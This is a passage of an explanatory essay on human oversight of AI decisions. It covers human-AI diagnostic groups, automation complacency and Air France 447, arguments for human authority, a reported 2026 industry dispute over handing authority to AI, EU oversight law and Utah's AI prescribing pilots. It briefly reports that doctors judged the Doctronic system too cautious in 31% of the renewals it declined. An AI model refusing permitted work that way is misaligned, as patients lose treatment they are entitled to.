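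Other ways of combining human and machine judgement work better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of doctors and AI systems beat groups of only doctors or only AI systems. The researchers combined diagnoses that people and machines had made separately, so nobody had to decide whether to trust the machine. This works because doctors and AI systems tend to make different errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time when their errors are unrelated, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same errors.

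In a Swedish breast screening trial with over 100,000 women, software estimated the risk in each scan and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Compared with sending every scan to two radiologists, this method found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%, according to results published in 2025. No group of scans went to the software alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added.

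### Bainbridge's irony

A person who is good at catching errors today may not stay good at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people get worse at skills they don't use, and they are bad at watching for rare events. So the more reliable the machine is, the less prepared the operator will be to take over when it fails, and those situations are likely to be unusually difficult.

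Suppose a reviewer checks 50 decisions a day. If the machine makes one mistake in 100 decisions, the reviewer sees one every two days on average. If it makes one in 10,000, the reviewer sees one every 200 working days, and will probably have stopped looking for mistakes long before then.

Air France Flight 447 is the standard example. In 2009, ice blocked its speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. The aircraft could still fly normally, but one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators noted that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

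There is some evidence of the same effect in medicine. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after the clinics introduced software that highlights suspicious growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

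Regular simulator practice helps, and airlines rely on it. But as Bainbridge noted, simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

### Who should have the authority

Suppose that machines eventually judge better than people in nearly every case, and that people no longer catch their mistakes. Someone could still hold that people should decide. One argument is based on accountability:

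1. When a decision harms someone, somebody should have to explain it, make amends and face the consequences.
2. A machine can't do this, because it has no money to pay and no licence to lose.
3. So a person should make or approve each important decision.

Accountability doesn't require a person to approve every decision. A carmaker is responsible for its brakes without approving each use of them, and a company could be responsible for its software in the same way. A human approver can even make accountability worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

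The argument from legitimacy concerns power over other people. People who live under a law or a court have a claim to be ruled by people they can question, persuade and remove. Even a wise ruler doesn't satisfy that claim if they can't be removed. This is a strong argument against giving a machine permanent power, but a weaker one against letting it decide particular cases, since power can be delegated and taken back, as parliaments already can with central banks.

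People also have a right to make choices about their own lives, even bad ones. A patient may refuse an operation that every doctor recommends, and would have the same right if the recommendation came from a machine that was always right about the medicine. But this right belongs to the patient, so it doesn't show that a doctor should decide instead of a machine. It also allows a patient who trusts the machine to follow its advice.

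A common reply to all three arguments is that an approver who can't judge the case adds nothing. An official who has to check 300 benefit decisions in seven and a half hours has 90 seconds for each, and will approve nearly all of them. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect.

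The reply is convincing where the approver's job is to check that an answer is correct, but much less so where the job is to consent or to set a goal. Few patients can judge a surgeon's technique, yet their consent still matters because the operation is on their body. Voters can likewise dismiss a government without being able to do its work. People can therefore keep authority over decisions without being experts in each one, as long as they understand what they are agreeing to and can still reverse it.

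### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly in late 2026 about whether humans should keep authority over decisions. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, had said in February that people will "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety are at stake. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

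Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month, and neither named Anthropic, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He thought the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposes the first and thinks the second is often desirable, though he would slow or stop some automation, for example where it threatens severe job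 losses. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

Amodei's earlier remark and his denial are consistent if the remark was about skill and the denial was about authority. For example, someone can want a computer to do the driving and still want people to write the traffic laws. But his denial is only about his own opinion, so it can't show what his employees think.

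The distinction is also less clear in practice than in his examples. A system that decides who gets a loan or a visa completes a task, but it also exercises power over the applicant. Many separate tasks can add up to something like government. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science, even if no one formally hands these fields over to machines. People who no longer understand a system can't make good use of their right to change it.

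Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, said in a lecture at Harvard that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will take over institutions. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks people share this view because they see a takeover as inevitable, not because they think it would be good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected to be ruled by a benevolent AI and didn't want to be. Expecting a takeover is not a reason to give up authority, but if enough people expect one, they may not try to keep any.

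### Duties of oversight

European law requires human oversight of some decisions. Under the EU's data protection rules, people have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a bank can't avoid the rule merely by having an employee sign the result.

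The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Overseers must also stay aware of their tendency to rely on machines too much. These rules formally address the complaint about approvers who can't judge the case, but a legal duty can't by itself keep reviewers alert or well practised.

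### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying the opposite approach, reducing human review as an AI system proves reliable. A state office can temporarily adjust existing rules for one AI product, under supervision. In January 2026 it made an agreement with the company Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. In October Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

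The table shows the planned stages, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, and *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) from ASCO AI in Oncology. A third company, Legion, also handles renewals.

| Company | A doctor approves each case first | A doctor reviews cases afterwards | Later |
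|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 | Next 1,000 | Random samples |
| Legion | First 250, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random samples |
| Nolla Health | First 100 | A stage of 500, with daily reviews | Weekly samples |

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned about only after the system was live. It argued that every prescription renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, because a drug may have stopped working or may interact with a new one. Without reassessment, it said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the system has to check for side effects and interactions and pass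 complicated cases to a doctor.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The system declined to renew in the remaining cases, and doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of those. All the reviewers worked with Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

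Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the standard that Utah set for Legion. But the State of Utah's undated presentation *Healthcare AI* reports that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. If so, a human doctor might not meet the standard either. Agreement is also an imperfect measure, because a doctor who disagrees with the system may be wrong.

Rare harms are also hard to detect in small samples. If 3% of prescriptions were dangerous, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none among 100, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So a perfect record in Nolla's first stage would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%. But some rural patients would otherwise wait weeks or go without treatment, so a doctor isn't always the right comparison.

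In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) would prefer a national licensing system, with common tests of competence that an AI system must pass before it treats anyone. Bressman objects that companies set their own benchmarks and study the results after release. This is a sensible criticism of how Utah chooses its standards, but under Bressman's proposal a machine could still qualify.

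In its staged Doctronic pilot, Utah uses doctors' review to gather evidence about the system, and it can reduce that review once it has enough evidence. People also keep authority because the state can cancel the pilot and patients can ask for a human doctor. Responsibility for errors is less clear. According to Drug Topics (2026), a Doctronic doctor will still appear as the prescriber in the later stages, when the system decides alone, and the company has accepted that it and its doctors are liable. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not yet decided whether a company in this position has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.
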